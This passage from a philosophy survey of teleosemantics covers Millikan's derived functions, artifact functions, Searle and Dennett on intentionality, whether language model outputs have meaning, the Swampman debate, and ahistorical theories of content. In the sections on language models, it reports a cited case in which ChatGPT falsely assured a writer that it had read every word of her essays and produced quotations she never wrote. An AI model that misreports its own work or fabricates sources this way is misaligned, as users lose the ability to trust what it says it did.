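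3. The mechanism hides the chameleon by producing the pattern, so the pattern has the derived proper function of hiding the chameleon.

If a mutation had produced the same pattern, the pattern would have no function, because a mutation has no function to pass on.

Millikan (2021) argues in *Biofunctions* that an adapted or derived function is an old, general function described by its result in one situation, so the theory does not create functions from nothing whenever it needs them. Her example is an adding machine that returns 237 on one occasion and 257,000 on the next. Both times, the machine has added the numbers someone entered. Learning fits the same pattern. Young sea otters learn to eat whatever their mothers eat. If a mother eats sea urchins, the state her pup acquires has the derived function of getting the pup to collect and eat sea urchins, whereas if she eats abalones, it has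 the function of getting the pup to eat those.

A product doesn't take on every function of its producer. The chameleon's pigment cells might also help to heal wounds, but the pattern wouldn't have that function, because the cells wouldn't heal wounds by producing the pattern.

Garson finds derived functions a cumbersome addition to a theory that should have covered such cases by itself. Capraru objects that Millikan ends up with two kinds of function and nothing that unites them. Roloff replies that some traits were plainly selected for producing relations, and that adapted and derived functions are only redescriptions of what those traits do. This reply seems right, and it also applies to Garson's own theory, since a synapse could outlast its rivals by producing a relation.

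It is less clear how much derived functions can explain. Roloff suggests that we have a mechanism whose relational function is to produce a concept of whatever we have just come across and use it to store information about that thing. Someone hearing about democracy for the first time would then acquire a concept whose function is to collect information about democracy. But that person has also come across a word, a speaker and perhaps a particular country. We would need to know which relation the mechanism was selected for before we could say which of these the concept is about.

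Roloff also answers Garson and Papineau's argument that drug addiction produces functions that don't come from the evolved learning mechanism. Millikan's full definition requires only that the production of the item approximate "in some undefined degree" to a Normal explanation, so the mechanism need not work in the Normal way. Without this allowance, a belief produced abnormally would have no function, and Millikan could not explain false beliefs. When someone takes a drug such as nicotine or an amphetamine, dopamine still strengthens the synapses, so Roloff concludes that the resulting behavior has a derived function. The reply works if this process is close enough to the Normal case, but the definition doesn't specify how close it must be.

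### What tools are for

On Millikan's theory, an intention has the function of bringing about the intended action. Someone who builds a device to open cans fulfills the intention to open them through the device. The device therefore has the derived function of opening cans, for the same reason that the chameleon's pattern has the function of hiding the chameleon. This is why a can opener that works on an entirely new principle still counts as a can opener.

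Most tools are copies of earlier tools, so they also have direct functions. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, people keep making screwdrivers because screwdrivers turn screws, so turning screws is their direct function. If you pick one up to drive a particular screw into a shelf, your intention also gives it the derived function of driving that screw.

The two kinds of function can conflict. Thomas Edison thought of the phonograph mainly as a machine for recording speech, such as dictation or the last words of the dying, and for years he resisted its use for music. Car makers put in a socket for lighting cigarettes, and drivers now use it mostly to power their devices. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, uses these examples to argue that makers' intentions don't determine what artifacts are for. Eaton proposes instead that a type of artifact has the function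 for which people select and reproduce it. Actual use doesn't determine function either. Paper clips are for holding papers together, even though only one in ten ever did so in one survey.

Eaton adds that it would take "magic or something like it" for a maker's goals to get into an inanimate object. Millikan's theory doesn't require this, because a derived function is a fact about how the object came to exist. The theory also covers Edison's first phonograph, which wasn't a copy of an earlier one. It was for dictation, because that is why Edison built it. Later phonographs were for music, because that is why people made more of them. We don't have to choose one of these as the real function of phonographs in general, as long as we say which machine and which kind of function we mean.

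### Does a derived function bring only derived content?

"Derived" has two meanings here. A derived proper function comes from the function of whatever produced the item, while derived intentionality comes from the intentionality of something else. On Millikan's theory, your beliefs have derived proper functions because belief-forming mechanisms produced them. But those mechanisms got their functions from natural selection, which isn't about anything, so the content of your beliefs can still be original. The content of a blue stripe on a map, by contrast, is derived, because the stripe has the function of showing a river only through a mapmaker's intention, which was already about the river.

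In 1980 John Searle argued that whatever aboutness a computer seems to have is only in the minds of the people who program and use it. He later made a similar claim about biological functions. On his view, nature contains only causes and effects, and we say that the heart is for pumping because we value survival. If he is right, teleosemantics is circular, because it explains mental content by appealing to functions that themselves depend on minds.

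Daniel Dennett replied in 1987 with a thought experiment. In it, you want to live to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen inside a robot that must protect you until then. While you are asleep, the robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and deal with rival robots, and it makes plans you never thought of. By Searle's standard, the robot's states are about things only because you built it for your own purposes. But Richard Dawkins had described animals as machines that genes build for their own survival. Dennett argued that if the robot's aboutness is derived because of where the robot came from, then ours is derived too.

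The comparison isn't exact, because you had thoughts about the future when you built the robot, while genes have no thoughts. Our content could therefore come from selection without coming from any other content, which would make it original by the usual definition. Dennett sometimes wrote as though "Mother Nature" had purposes, which would make the two cases alike. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that at the time he also seemed to treat our own intentionality as a useful way of describing people. Someone who wants a more literal account of thought can't use the argument without also treating intentionality that way.

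Dennett's story does raise a different problem for Searle. Suppose the robot registers a ravine ahead and turns aside. You never had a thought about that ravine, so the robot's state can't have got its content from one of your thoughts, as the stripe on the map got its content from the mapmaker's thought. At most, you gave the robot the general function of avoiding whatever would damage it, and whatever else determines the state's content depends on the robot and the ravine.

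Eaton's discussion of dog breeding suggests a further distinction, between intentions that supply content and intentions that only help to decide which things survive. Breeders gave the Basset Hound its long ears, which trap scent, because they wanted dogs that could track small game. Yet it would be odd to say that a hound on a rabbit's trail represents the rabbit only in the way a map represents a river. The breeders chose among dogs according to how well the dogs tracked, so we can explain what the hound's states are for by what similar states did for earlier hounds, without mentioning what the breeders thought. The stripe that marks a river on a map has no such history apart from the mapmaker's intention and the conventions of maps. So a function's history can include people's intentions without the resulting content being merely derived.

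### The case against meaningful outputs

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a sentence has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models lack those intentions.

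Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes that Sita means one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If that is right, Sita's intention settled which kind of bat the sentence was about, even though the listeners understood it differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also consider the sentences "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. They say that if a language model produced these sentences without intending one reading, nothing would determine who was wearing whose glasses.

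They then extend the argument to all words. Any string of letters could mean endlessly many things, and convention narrows these down. But "boot" means footwear in Canada and can mean the back of a car in Britain. Something must therefore settle which convention applies, and they hold that the speaker's intention does.

The examples show that intentions settle some meanings when people talk, but they leave open whether something else could settle the meaning of "Madrid is the capital of Spain" when a machine produces it. There are three main proposals for what that could be.

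### Designers' intentions

Suppose a father and son, both named Samuel, share an email account, and a bank's computer sends "Samuel" a message about a car loan. The message refers to only one of them, though nobody at the bank was thinking of either. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay in the journal nonsite, uses a case like this to argue that people's general purposes can give meaning to sentences that nobody composed. If a thermostat displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" and it is 70.3 degrees, the sentence is true because the thermostat's makers designed it to display truths about the temperature. ChatGPT's designers likewise intended it to produce true sentences that answer people's questions, so the essay concludes that its sentences can be true or false.

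This proposal is plausible for the thermostat, whose designers decided what the display would mean. ChatGPT's designers didn't decide what each of its possible sentences would mean. They wanted true sentences of English, and a sentence can be true only if it already has a meaning. So the proposal seems to depend on English to supply the meanings. The designers' intention explains at most why the output counts as English rather than as marks that merely look like it.

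It also reveals little about what goes on inside the model. A thermostat's designers gave its sensor the job of registering temperature, but nobody assigned individual jobs to a language model's internal states. Those states are products of training, which may have rewarded something other than what the designers wanted.

### Chains of communication

Saul Kripke argued that we can refer to people we know almost nothing about. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein, because they got the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. Steffen Koch argued in 2025 that language models can join such chains. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Koch holds that a model can inherit the reference of at least names from its training text.

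The nonsite essay objects that training treats the text only as data about which words follow which, not as sentences about anything. Someone could count how often "and" occurs in books by Kant without caring what Kant meant. The essay supports this partly with ChatGPT's answers to questions about how it works, which are weak evidence. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) discusses a conversation in which ChatGPT produced assurances that it was reading "every word" of a writer's essays when it hadn't retrieved them.

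The comparison with counting is also misleading. A language model produces sentences containing "Einstein", and which sentences it produces depends on how people used the name, whereas someone who counts Kant's uses of "and" doesn't go on to use the word as Kant did. Still, this may not be enough for reference. Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, so a defender of Koch needs something in the model that plays the role of that intention. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* raises the related worry that reference becomes "too thin" if it is only a historical connection between an output and an object.

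Even if the chain holds, it doesn't show that the model has any internal state about Einstein. Kripke argued that reference requires very little of the speaker. Someone who has overheard a conversation about Botticelli can say it was about Botticelli while thinking that Botticelli is a kind of pasta.

### The functions of words

Millikan's theory of language offers a way to avoid relying on speakers' intentions. In *The Language - Thought Partnership*, Millikan (2014) says that a word or grammatical form has a "stabilizing function", which is whatever it does that keeps speakers using it and hearers responding to it in the same way. Sentences that state facts, for example, have the function of producing true beliefs in hearers. They don't have to succeed even most of the time, but if they never did, hearers would stop believing them and speakers would stop using them.

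A stabilizing function can exist without anyone knowing about it or intending it. When a small child says "More juice!", one function of the words is to make an adult believe that the child wants juice, though the child may have no concept of belief. A speaker's purpose also gives the words a derived function, which can conflict with the stabilizing one, as when someone lies.

Jumbly Grindrod applies Millikan's theory to language models, arguing that we should ask what makes words meaningful rather than whether the model meets the conditions for having thoughts. Words belong to a language that already exists, and a model's outputs can be meaningful because they draw on it. Millikan's idea of copying shows how this could work. People kept writing "salt" because it got results, so the word was in the training text and the model produces it. If English speakers had used a different word, the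 model would have produced that one. The model's "salt" is therefore a copy in Millikan's sense, and it has the same direct function as anyone else's, whatever the model does or doesn't intend.

Ambiguous words are harder to account for. Someone who follows Millikan could say that the two words spelled "bat" have separate histories, and that each output is an instance of the word it was copied from. When a chatbot answers a question about caves, its "bat" presumably owes more to sentences about animals than to sentences about baseball. But training mixes both histories into one set of numbers, and we might not always be able to separate them. A word's history also doesn't settle whose red glasses Maya was wearing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye may be right that some outputs have no definite reading, but it doesn't follow that all outputs lack one.

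Stone and Stojnić reach a conclusion close to Grindrod's by appealing to social conventions and the mechanical side of human speech. "Meaning is a low bar," they write, and a chatbot can clear it without having a mind. They point out that we need meanings to explain what chatbots get wrong. In the conversation about the essays, ChatGPT produced quotations that the writer never wrote. We can call them fabrications only because the surrounding sentences mean that the quotations come from the essays. This is a good reason to interpret the outputs as English, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept it. They agree that the outputs seem meaningful and that people can learn from them, so they could say that the fault lies in what readers are led to believe.

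Of the three proposals, this one seems to me the best account of the outputs, because the other two rely on it or on something like it. It also implies the least about the model. A photocopier that copies "Madrid is the capital of Spain" produces a meaningful and true sentence, but nothing inside it is about Madrid. A language model, unlike a photocopier, composes new sentences, many of them true, so something in it must explain how it chooses the words. We can't tell from the functions of the words whether that something represents Madrid or only how people write about Madrid.

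### Functions inside the machine

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) do consider what must happen inside a system for its output to have content. They imagine SmartCredit, a neural network that gives a loan applicant named Lucie a score of 550. For the score to mean that Lucie is a high risk, the system must represent Lucie, represent high risk, and apply the second to the first, which philosophers call predication. Cappelen and Dever suggest that an act counts as predication because it has the function of leading to judgments that guide action. They compare wasps that trainers have taught, using sugar, to fly toward the smell of explosives. Such a wasp classifies an object as smelling of TNT by flying to it.

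SmartCredit would then need an inner state with a function like this. Cappelen and Dever say the function could come from the designers' intentions, from whatever counts as "survival" for the system, or from the goals of the people and the system together. They don't choose among these, but they say the choice should depend on which would give the system's interpreters the most knowledge. That rule is sensible for a bank that wants to understand its software, but it wouldn't establish that the software has original intentionality, because it appeals to what interpreters can know. Survival is the only source that doesn't already involve somebody's goals, and to use it we would have to say what survives when a network is trained, and why.

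## Swampman and the replies that keep history

On a selected-effect theory, something with no past has no functions, however well it works. In 1976 Christopher Boorse used this fact to argue against Wright's theory of functions. He imagined a population of rabbits that came into existence by accident, and claimed that we could still say what their parts were for. If he is right, these rabbits' eyes can be for seeing even though nothing selected them. The best-known objection of this kind is about thoughts rather than eyes.

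### Davidson's duplicate

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of it. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell that it isn't Davidson.

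Davidson says Swampman still differs from him. It can't recognize his friends, because it has never met them. It can't mean what Davidson meant by "house", because it didn't learn the sound in a setting that would give it that meaning, or any other. Davidson concludes that Swampman means nothing by its sounds and has no thoughts.

Davidson, who came up with the most famous counterexample to historical theories of content, held such a theory himself and accepted that Swampman has no thoughts. His theory holds that thoughts get their content from a person's past dealings with the world, rather than from selection. For example, if sightings of the moon, and nothing else, lead someone to accept a certain sentence, the sentence probably means that the moon is there. Millikan had already described an accidental double in 1984 and said it had no thoughts because it lacked the right evolutionary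 history. Swampman lacks both that history and the personal history that Davidson's theory requires.

As an objection to teleosemantics, the argument goes like this:

1. As soon as Swampman exists, some of its states have content.
2. Swampman has no history of selection.
3. Therefore, a state can have content without a history of selection.

A neural network that matched a trained one by accident would raise the same question. Many people find premise 1 obvious. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which philosophers who favor naturalistic theories gave Swampman as their main reason for not accepting teleosemantics.

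Premise 1 doesn't require Swampman to have all of Davidson's thoughts, and nearly everyone agrees that Swampman lacks some of them. It can't remember Davidson's childhood, and if it thought it was going home to its wife, it would be mistaken. It may not be able to think about water either. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. He argued that people there wouldn't mean water by "water", even if they were physically just like us. Many philosophers agree, and so may doubt that a newly formed Swampman can think about water in particular, whether or not they accept teleosemantics.

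The objection is stronger for simpler thoughts. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, grants that it seems odd to deny that Swampman can represent the wetness of the water it is standing in, or the attractions of the dry bank, given that it will climb out. Both sides agree that its brain does everything Davidson's brain would have done, but they disagree about whether any of its states is true or false.

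### Misleading appearances of design

One way to resist premise 1 is to explain why we would believe it even if it were false. Neander points out that nothing in nature is as intricately organized as an eye unless natural selection or some other process designed it. We are therefore used to inferring that whatever looks designed has a function. This inference is reliable for real animals but not for Boorse's rabbits.

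Dretske makes a similar point with a car. A freak storm in a junkyard throws together a molecule-for-molecule copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of the copy's "gas gauge" doesn't move with the amount of gas in its "tank". A gauge is broken only if it can't do something it was supposed to do. Nobody designed this one to do anything, so it isn't broken, even though our first reaction is to say it is. Dretske thinks that if we should correct that reaction, perhaps we should also correct our first reaction to Swampman.

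The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we could agree with Dretske about the gauge without agreeing about Swampman. An ordinary gas gauge has only derived intentionality, so we should expect a gauge that nobody made or used not to be about anything. Swampman's states don't seem to need a maker or user to be about something. Neander's explanation would account for our conviction whether or not that conviction is true, so it can weaken premise 1 but can't refute it.

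*Teleosemantics and Swampman* adds an independent reason for doubt. It describes a machine that makes a mold of an object, shrinks the mold and fills it with plastic. If you put in a hat, you get a model of that hat, because it was the template. If the machine malfunctions and produces a blob that happens to look like Elvis, the blob isn't a model of Elvis. The paper argues that the cerebral cortex also builds models, whose parts represent whatever shaped them. Nothing in the world shaped Swampman's brain, so its "models" represent nothing.

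Swampman could still use its inner structures, just as you could find your way around Davidson's house with a rock that happened to have the same layout. We could even explain what Swampman does by treating these structures as about whatever they fit best. The paper calls this "pragmatic" content, but content of this kind gives us no way to identify certain mistakes. Suppose Davidson mistakes an elm for a beech. His judgment is false because beeches shaped the model he applied. If Swampman has a structure that fits elms and beeches equally well, nothing determines which tree it would be wrong to apply the structure to.

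This argument depends on an empirical theory of the cortex that might be false. It also seems to show only that some of Swampman's states lack definite content. The argument is less convincing for the thought that it is wet here, since there is no obvious rival to wetness as the content of that thought.

### Real kinds

Perhaps it doesn't matter how strong our intuitions are. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Millikan considers whether the dispute is just about words. William James described campers who argued over whether a man had gone around a squirrel. The man had circled a tree, but the squirrel had kept to the far side of the trunk, always facing him. He had gone around it in one sense and not in another, and there was nothing more to discover. Millikan argues that the Swampman dispute is different because "thought" picks out what she calls a real kind.

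A real kind is a group whose members are alike for a reason, so we can learn about some of them by studying others. Samples of gold are alike because they have the same inner structure. Frogs are alike because their genes are copies of earlier frogs' genes and because selection keeps removing harmful mutations. You can therefore learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, even though no two frogs have exactly the same genes. Millikan counts even 1969 Plymouth Valiants as a rough real kind.

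Millikan argues that Davidson and Swampman belong to one real kind because they have the same inner structure, and that you and Davidson belong to another because you are both human. It doesn't follow that you and Swampman share any real kind. We can reason that humans salivate, so Davidson probably does, so Swampman probably does too, but Millikan says this is only logic, because nothing connects Swampman with humans in general. If we count all possible accidental people as members of one kind, we can pass by tiny steps from them to accidental starfish and accidental Eiffel Towers. Human psychology therefore doesn't apply to Swampman. Millikan adds that if cannibals could make good soup from Swampman's brain, making soup would be its function just as much as thinking. The brain isn't for anything, so it can't work correctly or incorrectly.

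The argument about kinds doesn't by itself show that Swampman has no thoughts. Octopuses aren't human either, and we don't conclude that they have none. Millikan can reply that octopus brains were at least selected for something. But that reply assumes that thinking requires a purpose, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Millikan's other argument challenges her opponents to explain what Swampman's thoughts are about. They might say that its "wife" thoughts are about Davidson's wife because Swampman is disposed to have them when she appears. But Swampman would also have them if it met a lookalike from Australia, and wouldn't have them if Davidson's wife wore a good enough disguise. Her opponents must say which of these possible meetings determine what the thoughts are about. They can't just choose the meetings that take place in normal conditions, because conditions are normal only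 for a certain kind of creature, and Swampman belongs to no species and has never lived anywhere. Someone might yet find a principled answer, and Millikan admits that putting the burden of proof on others "is not the best way of arguing", but the challenge is fair.

### The comparison with water

Papineau used to say that a powerful theory of content could override our intuitions about Swampman. A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, then asked whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople and eat them. Papineau's first thought was that Swamppeople might be conscious even without beliefs. But most people think cows and pigs are conscious, and many still eat them because they assume these animals don't make plans or pursue projects. A creature whose states had no content couldn't make plans either, yet it would clearly be wrong to kill a Swampman for meat.

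David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had raised a similar objection in 1997. Suppose that part of your brain fails, so that you can no longer form certain beliefs, and surgeons replace it with a silicon implant that does the job perfectly. You would have no reason to complain that natural selection didn't produce the implant. A defender of teleosemantics could say that the implant gets its functions from the engineers who designed it. So suppose instead that a copy of the implant formed by chance in the laboratory overnight, and the surgeons used the copy by mistake. You would still have no reason to complain. It seems that we don't value our beliefs for their history of selection, which makes it hard to see how that history could give them their content.

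Papineau answers both objections in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001). We ordinarily identify beliefs by the role they play in people's lives, just as we identify water by its look, its taste and the fact that we can drink it. Chemists discovered that H₂O fills the water role. According to teleosemantics, states with a history of selection likewise fill the belief role in the actual world. We care about the role, so if you were dying of thirst on a distant planet and found a pool of XYZ, you would be delighted. This wouldn't cast doubt on the claim that water here is H₂O.

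On this view, only real cases, not imaginary ones, could refute teleosemantics. The theory could allow for a few real exceptions, as chemists can allow for the odd molecule of heavy water, but Papineau accepts that it would be false if there were many actual Swamppeople.

The reply works, but it leaves open whether Swampman has beliefs. He has none if "belief" always refers to the kind of state that fills the role in our world, but plenty if it refers to whatever fills the role in the imagined situation. Papineau said in 2001 that teleosemantics was compatible with either view. If so, its central claim is only that the contentful states in our world have histories of selection, not that content requires such a history. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson replied in 2002 that the theory now looked like little more than a variety of functionalism.

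By 2022 Papineau's position was firmer. He held that "belief" names a kind whose essence is a history of selection, so Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent". This makes the comparison with water more important. Peter Schulte objects to the comparison because H₂O explains how water behaves now, whereas a history of selection doesn't explain what a state does now.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson point out that people can tell true beliefs from false ones without knowing any biology. Papineau agrees, but says biological history should still interest us because history helps us understand things whose workings we know only in part. If someone is using a machine as a spinning wheel, for example, its quirks make more sense once you learn that it was built as a bicycle. That is a good reason to study where our mental states come from, but it doesn't show that their origin is part of what makes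 them mental states.

### Real creatures without the right history

Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp*, sums up a common response to Swampman as "he's simply not real, or even realistic". Millikan jokes that Swampman may even be impossible. Biologists say that throwing the right parts together isn't enough to form large molecules such as hemoglobin. Physics may allow the decay of a body to run in reverse, but a Swampman formed this way would also run backward, so its meals would eventually come out as fresh hamburgers.

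Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, tries to restate the objection with animals that really existed. Suppose a mutation gives a primitive animal a new inner state that occurs when a certain predator is near and makes the animal flee. The animal lives longer than others and passes the state on to many offspring. According to teleosemantics, the offspring's state represents the predator but the parent's represents nothing, though parent and offspring behave the same way. Every type of innate representation must have first appeared in an animal like this parent, so many such animals must have existed.

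Peters is right that we can't dismiss these animals as fictional. But denying content to the mutant's new state is much easier than denying all thought to Swampman. Anyone who accepts the selected-effect theory already holds that the first useful effect of a mutation isn't yet a function. Few of us are sure that a single new reflex in a simple animal represents anything, whereas Swampman appears to have a whole mental life.

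*Functions and mental representation* describes a case closer to Swampman, in which existing genetic engineering could produce human-like individuals who aren't products of natural selection in the sense teleosemantics requires. It concludes that content had better not depend on such selection. It would be very hard to deny that these people had thoughts. A defender of teleosemantics might look for the individuals' functions in the engineers' intentions, as with the designed implant, but would then have to explain why their thoughts aren't merely derived from the engineers'.

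### The argument from experience

So far, a defender of teleosemantics could say that Swampman has experiences but no thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that makes this hard to maintain:

1. What you experience at a given moment depends only on your physical state at that moment.
2. Swampman is in the physical state that Davidson was in. If Davidson was having a sensation of red, so is Swampman.
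3. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it seems to Swampman that it is seeing something red.
4. Its seeming to you that you are seeing something red is a state with content.
5. Therefore, Swampman has a state with content.

Dretske rejects step 1, which many philosophers find plausible. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995) he defended what he called the Representational Thesis. Skokowski, in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, reports it as the claim that all facts about the mind are facts about representation, and that all facts about representation are facts about functions of carrying information. On this view, experiences are representations, and what they represent depends on functions, so Swampman, which has no functions, has no experiences.

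Dretske's view is consistent but hard to believe. On his view, if Swampman touched a hot stove, it would scream and pull its hand away but feel nothing. According to Peters, Michael Tye at first held that Swampman would be conscious but later agreed with Dretske.

Peters argues that views like Dretske's also threaten to make consciousness useless. If the first animal with a certain inner state was unconscious and its conscious offspring behaved exactly as it did, consciousness seems to make no difference to behavior. This doesn't strictly follow, since different causes can have the same effect. You might pull your hand away because it hurts, while another creature does so for some other reason. But Swampman's nerves and muscles do exactly what Davidson's would have done, and for the same physical reasons. If Davidson's pain consists partly in facts about the distant past, it is hard to see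 what the pain adds to those physical causes.

A defender who accepts step 1 has to reject step 3 or step 4. Someone who rejects step 3 must say that Swampman has a sensation of red although nothing seems red to it, and it is unclear what such a sensation would be like. Someone who rejects step 4 must say that something does seem red to Swampman, but that this seeming can't be true or false in the usual way. Rejecting step 4 fits the traditional idea that we can't be wrong about how things seem to us, though many philosophers think we can be. It also limits what teleosemantics explains, because if things can seem a certain way to a creature without functions, one kind of aboutness doesn't come from functions and needs a different explanation.

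### How long Swampman would have to wait

Davidson allowed that Swampman could eventually have thoughts. In a footnote, he says that it "simply needs time" to acquire a history that would make it sensible to say that it remembers or thinks about things.

Shea's theory explains how Swampman could come to have representations quite soon, because it lets functions come from learning and survival as well as evolution. Swampman has no evolutionary past, but it can immediately begin to learn and keep itself alive. Suppose it gets hungry and finds some apples in Davidson's kitchen. Eating them helps keep it alive and reinforces the behaviour that led to them. If it can get apples from different starting points and in different conditions, getting apples becomes one of its task functions. The inner states that guide it to the apples can then represent where the apples are.

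Historical theories differ on whether Swampman could ever come to have thoughts of its own, because they differ on whether learning can create functions by itself. On Millikan's view, learned states get their functions from learning mechanisms that evolved to produce them, and Swampman's learning mechanisms didn't evolve. On Garson's view, synapses can acquire functions by outlasting their competitors, which could happen in Swampman's brain as in anyone else's.

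Even on Shea's view, Swampman wouldn't acquire all its contents at once. Its states for finding food might have content within a day or so. But Millikan notes that some thoughts, such as thoughts about molybdenum, may never make any practical difference to the person who has them. If Swampman's "molybdenum" state never helped it do anything, it is hard to see how the state could get content in this way, even if Swampman talked fluently about metals.

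Allowing for later learning makes the historical view easier to accept, because we no longer have to say that a Swampman who has lived among us for ten years has no thoughts. The first few minutes are still a problem. Swampman climbs out of the water as soon as it forms, and might do so again a week later because of the same kind of process in its brain. On Shea's view, that process might involve a representation of the bank only the second time. This is strange, but similarly, a new sound isn't a word the first time somebody makes it, and it can become one without any change in how it sounds.

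Gradual acquisition is harder to accept for experience than for content. In 1998 Tye suggested that Swampman's states could come to represent what they track once it was functioning well where it had settled. Peters objects with the example of a creature that always runs away from certain harmless animals. Running away wastes its energy, so on Tye's proposal the inner state that makes it run represents nothing. Then the animals catch a disease that would kill the creature. Running away now protects it, so the state acquires content and, if content makes such states conscious, becomes conscious too. Nothing inside the creature has changed. This may be acceptable in a theory of content, since what a state is about may depend on the creature's surroundings, but it is very hard to believe that a disease in one animal could make another animal conscious.

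## Theories that do without history

Suppose lightning makes an exact duplicate of a frog. The duplicate snaps at passing flies and gets a meal, and it snaps at passing pellets and gets nothing, just as the original would have. If we say that the original's signal means "flying insect over there", we can predict which of its snaps will succeed. But the same prediction works for the duplicate, so it is hard to see what the original's history adds. Papineau thinks the duplicate's signal has no content, yet he conceded in 2022 that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today.

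Several philosophers have therefore tried to define content by what a system is like now. On their theories, Swampman can have contentful states almost as soon as it forms. But because these theories don't appeal to selection, they need another standard of success and failure. We can also test each standard on a hypothetical neural network trained to sort photographs of skin moles into harmless and dangerous. Its training is over, a hospital uses it every day, and it does nothing to keep itself running.

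### Success semantics

In 1927 the philosopher Frank Ramsey considered a chicken that won't eat a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that we might therefore call the chicken's behavior a belief that they are poisonous.

J. T. Whyte developed this suggestion in 1990 into a theory called success semantics. On this theory, a belief and a desire together cause an action, and the belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action will fulfill the desire. Papineau uses nearly the same rule in the second step of his theory, but he holds that past selection determines what a desire is for. Whyte holds instead that a desire is for the outcome that typically results from it and makes it go away. Thirst, for example, is a desire to drink because it leads to drinking, which ends the thirst.

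Ludwig Wittgenstein objected to an earlier theory of desire because it implied that if a punch in the stomach took away his appetite for an apple, he had wanted the punch. The word "typically" lets Whyte answer that punches don't usually end hunger. But nothing is typical for Swampman yet, because it has never been hungry before. We would have to consider what its hunger would lead to in various situations, and then choose which situations count.

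The rule for beliefs has the same problem as Papineau's, since an action can fail even when the beliefs behind it are true. Nanay revised success semantics to deal with objections, as did Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel, but González de Prado Salas argues in *Still Unsuccessful* (2018) that the revised versions fail too.

If we set these problems aside, Swampman has beliefs from the start according to success semantics. Swampman wants to be dry, and one of its states makes it climb onto the bank. Climbing onto the bank will fulfill that desire only if the bank is dry, so the state is a belief that the bank is dry.

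The mole network has no desires, so on this theory its states have no content. A chess program does seem to want to win. But it stops looking for moves when a game ends, whether it has won or lost, so by Whyte's test a program that usually loses would seem to want to lose.

### What would help the organism

Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, keeps the idea that a state represents what it has the function of carrying information about, but replaces the historical account of functions. On Nanay's account, an organism's trait has the function of doing F at a given time if and only if

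- there are relatively close possible worlds, other than the actual one, in which the trait does F at that time and this contributes to the organism's inclusive fitness, and
- some of these worlds are closer to the actual world than any world in which the trait does F at that time without contributing to the organism's fitness.

On one theory that does without history, a trait has, roughly, the function of doing whatever would help the organism if the trait did it. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, because pumping would help. To exclude far-fetched benefits, the theory counts only those in close possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and it is closer the less it differs from how things are. You would be safer if wiggling your ears killed every approaching predator, but a world where that happens is too remote to give your ears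 that function.

Swampman's heart would also help it by pumping, so it has the function of pumping as soon as it exists. Nanay's theory of content, however, covers only what he calls pragmatic representations, the states that directly guide actions. To pick up a cup, for example, you have to represent where it is, how big it is and how heavy it is. Swampman can therefore represent where the bank is while climbing out of the water, but the theory leaves open whether Swampman believes anything about the bank.

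An accurate representation can also be fatal. If someone throws a hand grenade at you, your brain may register its position accurately enough that you catch it. Nanay answers that in close possible worlds the same information would have let you duck.

It is less clear which worlds are relatively close. Nanay says this depends on the explanatory context. If that means what somebody wants to explain, then a state's content depends on that person's interests, which also have content that needs explaining.

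The mole network isn't an organism and has no offspring or relatives, so nothing it does could contribute to its fitness. It may help its users survive, but smoke alarms do too, and we don't conclude from this that they have original intentionality.

Papineau also counts Marshall Abrams among those who reject history. However, in a 2002 dissertation, *Probabilistic Foundations of Teleology and Content*, Abrams rejected only the appeal to selection and defined functions by comparing certain past probabilities and the fitness of certain ancestors. Swampman has no ancestors, so its parts have no functions under this definition either.

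### Hundertmark's dilemma

Hundertmark (2023) argues in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* that theories like Nanay's either make content too easy to lose or rely on history after all. These theories all depend on what a system is disposed to do, and a system can have a disposition without displaying it. A sugar cube wrapped in plastic film, for example, is still soluble even though the film keeps it from dissolving in water. So when we ask what a creature's states would do for it, we must decide whether to hold its actual circumstances fixed.

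Nanay's theory, which does without history, has trouble with a zoo animal whose keepers control all its breeding. Nothing the animal does would increase its fitness, so on Nanay's view it has no pragmatic representations and is incapable of action, though it walks about and eats. Hundertmark raises a similar problem for Timothy Schroeder's theory, which holds that a state represents what a regulating process would correct it to match. In a pitch-dark room nothing would correct your visual states, so on this reading they would have no content, even though people can hallucinate in the dark.

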